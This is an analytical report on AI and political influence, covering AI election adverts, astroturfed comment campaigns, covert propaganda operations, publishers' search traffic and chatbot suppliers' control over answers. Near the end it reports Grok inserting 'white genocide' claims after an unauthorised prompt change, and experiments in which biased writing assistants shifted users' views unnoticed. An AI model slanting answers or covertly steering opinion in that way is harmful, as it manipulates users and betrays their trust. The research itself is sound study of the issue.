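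The result has several other explanations. In an interview for *How Talarico beat Musk's millions in Texas* (Mesa, 2026), Talarico's lead strategist, Andrew Mamo, credits an early run of positive television adverts. Voters who had already seen Talarico talk about his faith and his teaching were less likely to believe he was an extremist. The campaign had the money for these adverts. Fortune (2026) reports that Talarico and allied groups spent nearly $30 million on adverts between the May runoff and early September, while groups supporting Paxton spent less than $3 million.

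Talarico also got a lot of free attention. In February CBS would not let Stephen Colbert interview him on television, so Colbert put the interview on YouTube. It had 85 million views across YouTube and social media by 18 February, and Talarico raised more than $2.5 million in a day. A strategist has an interest in crediting the strategy, but those figures show how much reach a campaign can gain from an established host and a publicised dispute. No AI advert in the race is known to have helped its sponsor as much as the interview helped Talarico.

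Paxton's side spent heavily later in the race, with Elon Musk putting at least $224 million into supporting him, according to Mesa. The Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) shows that outside groups paid for 82.5 per cent of the $112 million of advertising in the race between 8 and 27 September, while Paxton bought almost none. By the middle of October, outside groups had spent $221.5 million against Talarico, according to Semblen's *Texas Senate 2026 ads* (2026). But Talarico's own campaign had raised $146.3 million, compared with $22.3 million for Paxton's, so neither man was a poorly funded outsider.

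National public opinion favoured Democrats. In a survey of about 100,000 midterm voters that Mesa cites, roughly nine in ten said living costs were a major or crucial influence on their vote for Congress, and about two-thirds thought President Trump's policies had contributed to inflation. Paxton also had his own problems, including a past indictment for securities fraud, though he was never convicted.

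### Why the results don't settle the question

Talarico's 12-point win does not show that the AI adverts had no effect, because nobody knows what the margin would have been without them. He would have won by 14 points without the adverts if they moved one voter in 100 from him to Paxton, and by 10 if they annoyed people enough to move one in 100 the other way. Polls taken before and after an advert could not reliably distinguish between these effects and no effect, because so much else was happening in Texas.

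Comparing many races would not show whether the adverts worked, because groups tend to spend most on attacking opponents who look likely to win. Heavily deepfaked candidates may therefore do well even if the adverts hurt them. The national result does not settle the question either. Republican groups paid for most of the AI adverts and their party lost badly, but the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and Republicans who used no AI also faced voters who were unhappy about prices.

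Ridout also raises the possibility that voters may recognise an advert as AI and still absorb its false claim, so even an obvious fake could lower their opinion of a candidate. The disclaimer study suggests the opposite, that awareness of AI makes people more sceptical of the message. Each effect could be real for some viewers, and an election result reflects only their combined effect, along with everything else that influenced the vote.

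Without AI, Paxton's supporters would probably have spent the same money on conventional attack adverts. The effect of AI is the difference between the votes moved by the AI adverts and the votes conventional ones would have moved, so it could be close to zero even if the AI adverts moved many votes. In the experiments with online advertisers, AI images did about as well as human-made ones on average, so a small difference is plausible in campaigns too.

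To test whether AI adverts are more persuasive, a campaign could randomly show some households an AI advert on streaming television and others a conventional advert with the same message, then ask both groups how they intend to vote. To reliably detect a difference of 1 percentage point, it would need answers from about 39,000 people in each group. The party committees and the largest outside groups could afford that. An organization that found an advantage would have good reason to keep the result from its opponents.

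## Case reports of mass letters, astroturfing and covert operations

One person can send any number of emails to a legislator or comments to a regulator, and the name signed on an email is weak evidence of who wrote it. In an election, each person has only one vote, however many adverts a campaign makes.

### Letters to state legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether American state legislators would answer letters written by a language model (*How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, Brookings). Student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes. Kreps and Kriner trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, on those letters and had it write new ones. They emailed 32,398 letters, some by the students and some by the model, to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies.

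The reply rate was only about 2 percentage points lower for the AI letters than for the students' letters. There was no clear difference on gun control, health and education, but the gap was about 4 points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. The students weren't the legislators' constituents either, so both kinds of letter were invented. The experiment showed that a model could replace a team of hired letter writers. A reply doesn't show that a letter of either kind changed a legislator's position, since an office can reply politely and do nothing else.

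The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. Some legislators spotted GPT-3's mistakes, such as a "Rebecca Johnson" who called herself a single father, but current models rarely make such mistakes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that congressional staff now use AI to sort constituents' letters, write speeches and draft amendments. If an office's software reduces letters to a count for and against, a well-written letter has little more influence than a clumsy one.

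Many congressional offices were already counting messages more than reading them. According to *How Congressional Offices Process Constituent Communication*, staff estimate that at least 66 per cent of incoming messages are form emails, which an organisation writes and a supporter only has to sign.

Mass fakery is also older than generative AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. Kreps and Kriner note that an astroturf campaign produced more than 8 million comments against it, while one student in favour used a script to produce 7 million. The manipulation was easy to spot because only 6 per cent of the comments were unique, but a language model can make every comment different.

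### The campaign against California's gas appliance rules

The best-known recent case concerns the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have charged manufacturers fees on gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The district had estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, it received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, whereas most agenda items attract fewer than ten.

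A Los Angeles Times investigation, reprinted by Government Technology as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who paid for the campaign or how much it cost.

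It is unclear how many of the people named on the emails agreed to send them. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If each email came from a different person, about 4 per cent of those contacted responded, a plausible rate for people who have joined campaigns before. But Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule that his agency had written.

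The district asked 172 of the supposed senders whether they had written the emails. Five replied. Two said they had, and three said they knew nothing about it. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share of unauthorised emails could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample probably wasn't random, since someone who has just learned of an email sent in their name has more reason to reply than someone who remembers sending it.

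No one has established that AI wrote the emails, either. Clevinger told Takemura that CiviClick did not use its AI tools in this campaign, and Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district never reached a firm conclusion. Many later accounts nevertheless describe 20,000 AI-generated comments. If Clevinger is right, the most cited example of AI astroturfing was ordinary mass emailing, possibly with forged signatures.

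The effect on the vote is also uncertain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, and Klink said in a sponsored article that CiviClick "made the ultimate difference". Klink and CiviClick both profit from that belief. The board also faced pressure from almost 40 local governments that opposed the rules and from a federal prosecutor who had threatened a court challenge to any ban or penalty on gas appliances. Two of the seven opponents would have had to change sides for the rules to win a majority.

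In the San Francisco Bay Area, a group called the Common Sense Coalition used Speak4, another platform that advertises AI, to email regulators about air pollution rules. The Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that supports stricter rules, says the coalition had the backing of the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron. A San Francisco Chronicle investigation, cited by CleanTechnica (2026), confirmed that at least 10 emails went out in people's names without their consent. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents had not sent them. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) describes officials in several American communities receiving large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

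In these cases, sponsors benefited mainly by hiding their role. Board members expect a gas company to object to a rule on gas heaters, but the same objection from thousands of residents suggests that voters could punish them at the next election for supporting the rule. Hiding the sponsor this way requires real names as well as varied letters, and an advocacy firm's database supplies the names.

California responded with a law that the governor signed on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026) gives the text, which bars anyone from knowingly using AI to make it seem that a real person wrote to or appeared before a public agency. AI systems do not count as members of the public under the state's open-government laws. People may still use AI for their own letters if they send roughly as many as a person ordinarily would.

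The ban covers only fakes made with AI. If CiviClick used no AI, the ban would not have applied to its campaign even if every email had been forged, though other fraud laws might have. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), the First Amendment Coalition, a free-speech group, feared that an agency could declare an honest writer to be an AI and leave their comment out of the record.

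### Planning objections and complaints in Britain

British planning disputes provide better evidence of citizens gaining a voice. Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, estimated that they had spent hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a building near their home into a mosque. They then created Objector, which scans a planning application, ranks possible grounds for objection and writes a letter, along with a speech for the planning committee. The service costs £45, according to The Negotiator's *‘Supercharged’ AI-created nimbyism to jam planning*. Residents pay for the letter and sign it themselves, so the council knows whose view it expresses.

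Objector's founders say that it levels the playing field, and it probably does against developers, who already employ planning consultants. But it does less for people who might live in the new homes. Most of them don't know that a particular application exists, while the neighbours do and have a strong reason to pay £45. Cheap objections may therefore help existing residents and disadvantage future ones, who were already poorly represented.

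The effect of an objection depends on who reads it. Planning officers, the professional staff who assess applications, are supposed to consider whether an objection raises a valid planning issue. *How AI is slowing down the planning system* argues that the number and length of objections do not affect how officers weigh them. A model helps here if it finds a relevant policy that the resident would have missed. Elected councillors also decide some applications, and RICS Land Journal, a magazine for surveyors, says that the number of objections carries political weight with them even when the objections have little substance.

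Objectors can also gain from delay. Officers have to deal with every letter that cites planning policy and case law, even if they suspect a chatbot invented some of it. Geoff Keal runs the company behind the Planning Portal, which handles about 95 per cent of applications in England. In Guildford Society's *Planning*, he says longer and broader objections are slowing the system. Delay may lead a developer who is paying interest on a loan to abandon or shrink a project, whatever the merits of the objections.

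People also disguise their interests in planning consultations. Murray reports in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist* that Aldo d'Aponte, the chief executive of a property company, pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections from invented neighbours to the London nightclub Heaven. The court gave him a 12-month conditional discharge and ordered him to pay £111 in total. That is a trivial sum for a property company, so the publicity was probably the greater punishment.

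Submissions are also increasing in other parts of local government. According to The MJ, a magazine for council managers, an AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one planning application in Manchester, and residents are using AI to write parking appeals and requests for official information. An association of senior council officers told the magazine that AI was increasingly driving up complaints, appeals and information requests. Residents mostly write these on their own behalf, and councils have to handle the extra work. As with consumer complaints in the United States, each person may benefit from using AI while the process gets slower for everyone.

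So far, British guidance deals with accuracy more than volume. The Planning Advisory Service's *Guidelines for AI Platforms Generating Planning Representations* ask services like Objector to label their letters as AI-assisted and not to invent case law. *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence*, official guidance for planning cases, makes people responsible for the accuracy and lawfulness of whatever they submit. These requirements would not stop an organiser from submitting a thousand accurate letters.

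### What happens to letters written without AI

Officials who suspect fakes can't restore the balance between the two sides by giving every letter less weight. Suppose 100 residents write to a council about a bus lane, 50 for and 50 against, and a company adds 400 letters against it under borrowed names. Officials who count every letter see 450 against and 50 for. If they guess that 80 per cent of the letters are fake and count each as a fifth of a person, they see 90 against and 10 for, so the supporters' share is still a tenth instead of half.

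The company's letters stop working only if officials identify the fakes or ignore all the letters. If they ignore all the letters, they also ignore the 100 residents, and the company can still send a lobbyist to meet the councillors.

American federal agencies are less exposed to this problem because rulemaking law does not require them to consider how many comments they receive. Marcum and Paine (2026), who both used to answer public comments as federal officials, say in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that agencies focus on the substance of distinct arguments, so one good technical comment can matter more than 100,000 identical ones. A large total mainly brings press coverage, and for a time people could inflate it without writing letters. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a flaw in the government's comment website that let anyone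 add up to 999,999 people to the displayed count. News reports cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants when the true figure was about 164,000. The government removed the flaw in September 2026.

Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators should rely more on polls and town meetings. Which of the two they choose affects who gains. In written testimony to Congress, Neblo (2025) reports that 22 per cent of American adults say they contacted their member of Congress in the past year, and estimates that the true figure is closer to one in seven. A representative poll would also cover the six in seven who did not, so replacing letters with polls could make officials better informed than they were before AI. Polls are less useful for local problems that only a few people know about, such as a dangerous junction.

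Town meetings favour people who have the time and confidence to attend. In Planning Magazine, the consultant Kelly Hickler points out that online comments had opened consultations to carers, shift workers and disabled people. If officials respond to AI by returning to in-person meetings, these groups are the most likely to lose their say. Identity checks are a milder remedy, but they put off people who fear a data leak or do not want an employer to see their opinion.

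AI assistance helps citizens less when nobody has to read what they write. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that an AI writing tool on a petition site changed the text of petitions but did not make them more successful. Unlike letters to a council, which has to open its post, petitions have to attract signatures from strangers.

### Covert operators and their audiences

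Covert operators on social media face the same difficulty as the petitioners. In May 2024 OpenAI published its first detailed report on influence operations that had used its models. It described five, from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. It rated none above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, because the operators had posted on several platforms but real people had not picked up or widely shared their content. In October 2024 OpenAI said it had still seen no operation use its models to build a viral audience.

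These reports are useful because OpenAI can see what operators asked its models to do and then look for the results online. But they cover only the operations it caught, and the company has an interest in reporting that misuse of its product achieved little. They also predate today's far more capable models. Independent checks on official findings may be getting harder in the United States. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that three government bodies, including the FBI, have cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign influence operations.

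C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that generative AI has lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to sell covert campaigns. That helps clients who previously could not afford one. It may not help the firms, which now have more competitors.

The clearest measurement of what a covert operator gains comes from DCWeekly.org, a Russian-backed propaganda site that posed as an American news outlet. Journalists at the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after it adopted a language model. Its output roughly doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*, and it covered a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles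 about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

That result fits an earlier survey experiment, *How Persuasive Is AI-generated Propaganda?*, in which GPT-3 could match real foreign propaganda under certain conditions with help from a fluent English speaker. The DCWeekly study adds evidence from an operation that was already running. But it has no comparison site that didn't use AI, so extra funding or a busier period of the war in Ukraine could account for part of the increase. It also measures output and the effect on people who read an article, but not the number of readers. If a site has 1,000 visitors who each read two articles, publishing 40 articles a day instead of 20 gives them more choice but doesn't necessarily persuade anyone else.

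DCWeekly's greatest success was a false story that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid. The BBC found that the site had helped to spread the story and that members of Congress had repeated it. A model could have written it in seconds, but the politicians gave it reach and credibility.

### The forecast of coordinated AI personas

In January 2026 a group of 22 researchers led by Daniel Thilo Schroeder published a forecast in *Science*, "How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy". They expect operators to run large numbers of AI personas, each with a lasting identity and a memory of past conversations, that would join online communities, adjust to how people respond and coordinate with one another. The researchers worry most about false consensus, in which people adopt an opinion, or keep quiet about their own, because everyone around them seems to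 agree.

Making certain views look more common than they are differs from winning an argument, and some people who counter propaganda already see it as the main danger. In interviews by Daepp and colleagues, Taiwanese fact-checkers and officials described deception as one part of this broader effort. An operator abroad also has less reason to fear prosecution or a damaged reputation than the Indian consultants in the same study did.

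The main objection is that a thousand personas without followers mostly reach each other. It draws on the limits to reach that Simon and Altay, and Nyhan and colleagues, describe for AI content in general. Personas can partly avoid this problem by commenting where an audience already exists, such as under a popular video, but they then compete with every other commenter, and the platform still decides whose comments appear first.

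The size of the venue probably matters more than the number of personas. In a neighbourhood group where 60 residents post regularly, 20 personas would make up a quarter of the participants. In a national debate with a million participants, an operator would need about 333,000 personas for the same share. The forecast is therefore most plausible for venues where few people usually take part, such as local groups, specialist forums and small-language communities. The air district in California was vulnerable for the same reason. Its board was used to receiving fewer than ten emails, so 20,000 overwhelmed it, though that many would hardly have registered among the 21.7 million comments on net neutrality.

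## Audience figures for publishers and influencers

A covert operator can create a thousand AI personas and still have no audience. Music streaming offers one of the clearest measures of how large the gap between output and attention can be, because streaming services record both what people upload and what listeners play.

### AI-made music on Deezer

The French streaming service Deezer uses software to detect tracks made entirely by AI. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that by October Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 of these tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. They attracted only 1 to 3 per cent of streams. In 2025 up to 85 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, which usually means that automated accounts play a track to earn royalties for its uploader. If AI tracks get 2 per cent of streams and 85 per cent of those are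 fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music is 0.3 per cent of all streams.

The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026) reports that AI uploads had reached about 75,000 tracks a day by April, up from 10,000 just over a year earlier. Deezer put AI tracks' share of streams at 1 to 3 per cent in both April and October, though the share could have tripled within that range.

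The two percentages also have different bases. Uploads are all new, whereas streams include decades of older songs, so most new tracks by human musicians also get few plays. If a fifth of all streams went to tracks uploaded since the start of 2025, AI's 2 per cent of streams would be a tenth of the listening to recent music. That is still far below AI's share of uploads, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the headline figures.

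Deezer also limits listening to AI tracks by leaving them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. Poor quality is unlikely to explain the low figure on Deezer, because in a blind test for the company in 2025, 97 per cent of people could not tell two AI songs from a real one. On Spotify, AI-generated bands draw millions of streams without listeners being told how the music was made, according to The Star.

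Wendel (2026), in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*, reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October, nearly 57 per cent already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought they had none. If a typical listener has saved 500 songs, an average of less than one AI song per listener, spread at random, would produce the 57 per cent. AI music can therefore reach most listeners while making up a very small share of what they stream.

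### AI-run news sites

As with music, anyone can publish thousands of news items, but a search engine, a social network or a reader still has to select them. Most news loses its value within days, so a new article faces less competition from old ones than a new song does, which could narrow the gap between output and attention. But people can enjoy a song without knowing who made it, whereas they have little reason to believe a report from an unknown site, which could widen the gap. Fake audiences are also less useful to a persuader than to a musician, because a bot that opens an article may earn its publisher some advertising money but can't be persuaded of anything.

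AI-run news sites can multiply with hardly any readers because their costs are so low. Suppose adverts bring in $5 per thousand page views. An article that costs $100 to write needs 20,000 views to pay for itself, and one that costs 5 cents needs only 10. By May 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, had counted more than 1,200 sites publishing AI-generated news with little or no human oversight. That count treats a site with ten readers the same as one with a million. Visokay and colleagues found that most of the growth in AI text was on websites that few others link to, which suggests that small audiences are the norm. An AI-run site can still matter if someone with a larger audience repeats its stories, as members of Congress did with DCWeekly's tale about the yachts.

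### Publishers' search traffic

Established publishers used to get many of their readers through search engines, but Google now answers more questions on its own pages. The figures on search referrals in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) come from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of publishers' websites. The last two columns of the table, which are not Chartbeat data, show how many of its page views a publisher would lose if search had originally supplied 20 or 60 per cent of them.

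| Size of publisher | Daily page views | Fall in search referrals over two years | Total loss if search supplied 20% | Total loss if search supplied 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1,000–10,000 | 60% | 12% | 36% |
| Medium | 10,000–100,000 | 47% | 9% | 28% |
| Large | More than 100,000 | 22% | 4% | 13% |

Dependence on search can matter as much as size. A small local paper whose readers mostly visit its website directly would lose about the same proportion of its page views as a large site that relies on search. The figures may also overstate the difference between small and large publishers. If Chartbeat sorts publishers by their current traffic, those that shrank most will have dropped into the smaller groups.

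The decline has since steepened. Google Search referrals fell by 34 per cent in the year to December 2025, and Southern (2026, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*) puts the annual fall at 40 per cent by September. In North America, search supplied 12 per cent of publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21 per cent a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*).

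Total page views have held up much better, falling by only 6 per cent worldwide between 2024 and 2025, which Axios describes as normal after an election year. Rijo reports that overall traffic also held up in the newer figures. Chartbeat (2026) points to growth in two other sources of traffic. Clicks from one page of a news site to another rose from about 38 to 41 per cent of the site's page views. Visits without a traceable source, which often come from emails, apps and private messages, rose from 7 to 10 per cent of traffic across Chartbeat's network.

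Internal clicks' share of page views rose from 38 to 41 per cent mostly because search traffic shrank. If a news site had 100 page views before and has 94 now, its internal clicks rose only from 38 to 38.5. The increase in traffic from emails and messages, at about a third, looks more like real growth.

Page views are also an imperfect measure of influence. If a publisher loses three visitors who would each have read one article, and a loyal reader opens three more, its page views stay the same but it reaches fewer people. The lost visitors probably didn't already know its work, and they may have had more to learn from it.

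Some individual losses are much larger. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) mentions a travel blog, The Planet D, that closed after its traffic fell by 90 per cent. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, told Britain's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89 per cent (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is the worst case, and a company in a dispute with Google has an incentive to cite it. Google referrals to Ziff Davis, a large digital publisher, fell by about 37 per cent, which is closer to Chartbeat's average (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*).

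### How much of the loss AI answers explain

Unlike traffic logs, an experiment can show whether AI caused these losses. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google on desktop computers and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. One group saw Google's usual results, including AI Overviews, the summaries that Google often places above its links. For a second group, the extension removed the summaries and moved the links up to fill the space. A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search, but many dropped out or found ways to avoid it.

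Google produced a summary for about 42 per cent of searches. In those searches, people who could see the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary links, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't, a reduction of 38 per cent. The researchers' more recent estimate of the reduction is 39.8 per cent. The summaries did not change how often people searched or clicked on adverts, so Google's business does not seem to have suffered. People who saw the summaries did not rate their searches as easier or the results as better.

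If the other 58 per cent of searches also led to 0.61 clicks each, the summaries reduced total clicks by about 16 per cent. The annual falls in Chartbeat's data are more than twice that. Summaries alone could explain a fall of 40 per cent only if they had newly appeared on almost every search that used to lead to a publisher. More likely, some people now ask a chatbot instead of Google, and changes in Google's ranking or in public interest in news explain part of the rest. The experiment also left out phones, where the effect may differ.

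*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) measures the effect of the summaries on a much larger scale, using Wikipedia. Google made the summaries standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until later, so the study compared monthly visits from search engines to about 500,000 English articles with those to the German or French versions of the same articles. By the end of 2024, the English articles had lost 5.45 per cent of their search visits relative to the German versions and 4.82 per cent relative to the French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

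Those figures are much lower than the experiment's 38 per cent, but they average over many readers who never saw a summary. Only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States. If the whole loss occurred there, American visits fell by 12 to 14 per cent, close to the 16 per cent the experiment implies for all searches. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement makes it fairly safe to say that AI summaries take a meaningful share of publishers' search visitors, though they probably account for less than half of the visitors publishers have recently lost.

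### Is a trusted name worth more?

A publisher known for checking its facts could become more valuable as fakes become common. The trial with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* supports this, since learning how hard AI images are to spot reduced cancellations by about one percentage point over five months.

Falling search traffic can cancel out a gain of that size. Suppose a newspaper has 100,000 subscribers and gains 500 new ones a month from people who find it through a search engine. If the share of subscribers who cancel over five months falls by one percentage point, the paper keeps 1,000 subscribers it would have lost. But if search visits fall by 40 per cent and new subscriptions fall in proportion, it misses out on 200 subscribers a month, or 1,000 over the same five months. A national paper with many subscribers and little reliance on search would gain more than it lost, while a new, little-known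 local outlet with few subscribers would lose more than it gained.

In *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, Clarkson-Bennett (2026) doubts that even well-known publishers are safe. He argues that direct visits and searches for publishers' names have been falling for some time, and that AI is not the root cause. This conflicts with Chartbeat's data, in which direct traffic grew. Publishers that pay for audience software may be better than most at keeping their readers, so both findings could be true of different sites.

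AI search doesn't seem to favor credible sources either. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) compared the sources behind 2.8 million search results collected in 2024 and 2025. AI search linked to fewer high-credibility sources than ordinary search, and to more low-credibility ones. References also made people trust AI results more. A publisher's reputation may therefore make an answer more convincing without bringing the publisher any readers. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside the summaries produced only about 8 per cent of all clicks.

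Chatbots also send publishers few readers. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled during 2025, but Axios reports that all chatbots together still supplied less than 1 per cent of publishers' referrals.

Some sites have gained from AI summaries. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research by Zhang and colleagues in which Reddit communities received more comments, from more people, after their posts became exposed to the summaries. Reddit has a data-sharing agreement with Google and is among the summaries' most-cited sources. Most of its contributors are ordinary people with no reputation as reporters, so in this case appearing in the summaries seems to have mattered more than having a trusted name.

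Licensing could replace some of the lost income. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* describes a survey of 280 media leaders, in which up to a fifth expected substantial revenue from AI companies in 2026. Media leaders have reason to hope for this revenue, yet most expected less. Amazon reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, just under 1 per cent of the newspaper company's 2024 revenue. If a large deal brings one of the world's best-known newspapers so small a share of its revenue, licensing is unlikely to make up for a 40 per cent fall in search traffic at a publisher that depends on that traffic.

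Small publishers may get nothing from AI licensing. Agarwal and Sen argue that large publishers can negotiate licences while small ones lack the bargaining power, which would concentrate payment and visibility among companies that already have plenty of both. They also point out that a licence fee doesn't replace the direct relationship that begins when somebody visits a site. That relationship matters more for influence than the fee does. A newspaper that has licensed its articles may still inform millions of people, but the AI company decides which facts they see and how to word them.

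### Influencers with an established following

An influencer's followers, like a newspaper's direct readers, have already chosen whom to hear from. Suppose a social network shows someone 50 posts a day, 20 from accounts they follow and 30 from strangers. If AI doubles the number of strangers' posts competing for those 30 places, each of their posts is half as likely to appear. The accounts the person follows keep their 20 places, so a following becomes more valuable relative to a good post by an unknown creator.

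The platform can undo this advantage by showing fewer posts from followed accounts. If it gives them 10 places instead of 20, established influencers lose half their exposure to this person without losing any followers. Influencers therefore depend on recommendation systems much as publishers depend on search, unless they can also reach people directly, such as through an email list.

AI seems to help some creators produce more and better work. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (2024), Eric Zhou and Dokyun Lee analysed more than 4 million works by over 50,000 users of an art-sharing platform. Over time, artists who adopted image generators produced about 25 per cent more, and viewers became about 50 per cent more likely to mark their work as a favourite. Favourites per view measure how much people like a picture they have seen, not how many people see it,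 so they don't show that the artists reached more people. Early adopters may also have lost their advantage as others caught up. There appear to be no comparable public data on whether AI has enlarged the audiences of political influencers, or whether small ones have gained more than established ones.

Fans' attitudes limit how far a well-known creator can automate. In the Deezer survey, 54 per cent of people thought it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a full track with little human involvement, while 45 per cent thought it acceptable to use AI to produce, mix or master one. Influencers can probably use AI for editing, subtitles and translation with little harm to their reputation, but this doesn't increase output as much as making fully synthetic videos does. They may not need the extra output, since creators who seldom discussed politics in the trial by Chmel and colleagues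 changed their followers' views about as much as those who did so constantly.

But people don't always act on such preferences. Many of the new Deezer subscribers with an AI track in their playlists had probably saved it without knowing it was AI-generated. If audiences can't tell the difference, human creators gain nothing from being human, and any advantage from an established following comes only from habit and familiarity.

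### Synthetic personalities and platform rules

Some people will follow a character they know is artificial. Lil Miquela, a computer-generated woman whom a Los Angeles company launched on Instagram in 2016, gained more than two million followers. She predates today's image generators, and paid staff wrote her posts and designed her pictures, so her success doesn't show that a cheaply made character can attract an audience. AI bands on Spotify are a closer example of cheap production, and they do get plays. But plays are weak evidence of attachment, because somebody who leaves a playlist running may never learn the band's name.

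The same caution applies to political personas, for which no reliable count of real followers seems to exist. People can buy fake followers as well as fake streams. If the share of fake followers were as high as the share of fake streams has been for AI music on Deezer, an account with 100,000 followers would have 15,000 real ones.

Platforms' rules on labels, payment and recommendations influence which of these accounts grow. Deezer labels AI tracks and refuses to pay royalties on manipulated streams. Before the end of 2026, it plans to let users hide AI music from their searches. YouTube requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic scenes and does not share advertising revenue on mass-produced or repetitive videos. These rules will probably favour established influencers, who appear in their own videos and have a history a platform can check.

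Payment rules only deter people who publish for money. Withholding royalties removes most of the reason to upload thousands of songs for bots to play. But a campaign or covert operator pays to be heard and has no royalties to lose, so its reach depends on whether the platform recommends its posts.

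## Evidence on the companies that run AI systems

The companies that run chatbots don't need a platform to recommend their posts, because their users start the conversations. These companies also decide how the chatbots answer. They could therefore gain influence even if everyone else had equal access to AI.

### Why equal access may not be enough

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that suppliers could favor one side even when both sides use the same model, by choosing "which positions their models will, and will not, argue for". Suppliers also have more control over accuracy than audiences do, since listeners in the team's experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones.

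Suppose the two sides in a referendum each pay for 10,000 conversations with the same chatbot. If it wins over 10 per cent of people for either side, each side gets half of the converts. If its training has left it with weaker arguments for No, and it wins over 10 per cent for Yes but only 6 per cent for No, then No gets 37.5 per cent of the converts for the same money. The gap between the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots in the 2024 election experiment was larger, though the voters may have caused it rather than the model.

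In the comparison of seven commercial models, suppliers rarely blocked political arguments outright, but a refusal can depend on the format. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), on that year's Swedish election, notes that a model may write a policy discussion but refuse to write a short persuasive post. Refusing all parties equally can still favour the large ones, which have staff to write the post instead.

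### Grok and the "white genocide" answers

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began telling people about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in response to unrelated questions. Velez and colleagues give questions about baseball and sinus treatments as examples. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, without authorisation. The company then published the prompts and promised stricter checks on changes to them.

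A supplier can therefore change what a chatbot tells all its users by editing a few sentences, without retraining the model. Users noticed Grok's answers almost immediately because they were so out of place, but a slant that fits the conversation would be harder to notice. Nobody measured whether Grok's answers changed any minds.

### Experiments with biased assistants

Maurice Jakesch, Mor Naaman and colleagues published an early experiment in 2023 in which about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one answer, and they leaned towards that answer in their writing and in a survey afterwards. Most of them didn't notice the bias, and the researchers got a similar result on a second topic, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

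*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, and some had an assistant that suggested biased endings to their sentences. Those with the assistant were almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those without it, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. About three-quarters of those with the assistant thought its suggestions were reasonable and balanced.

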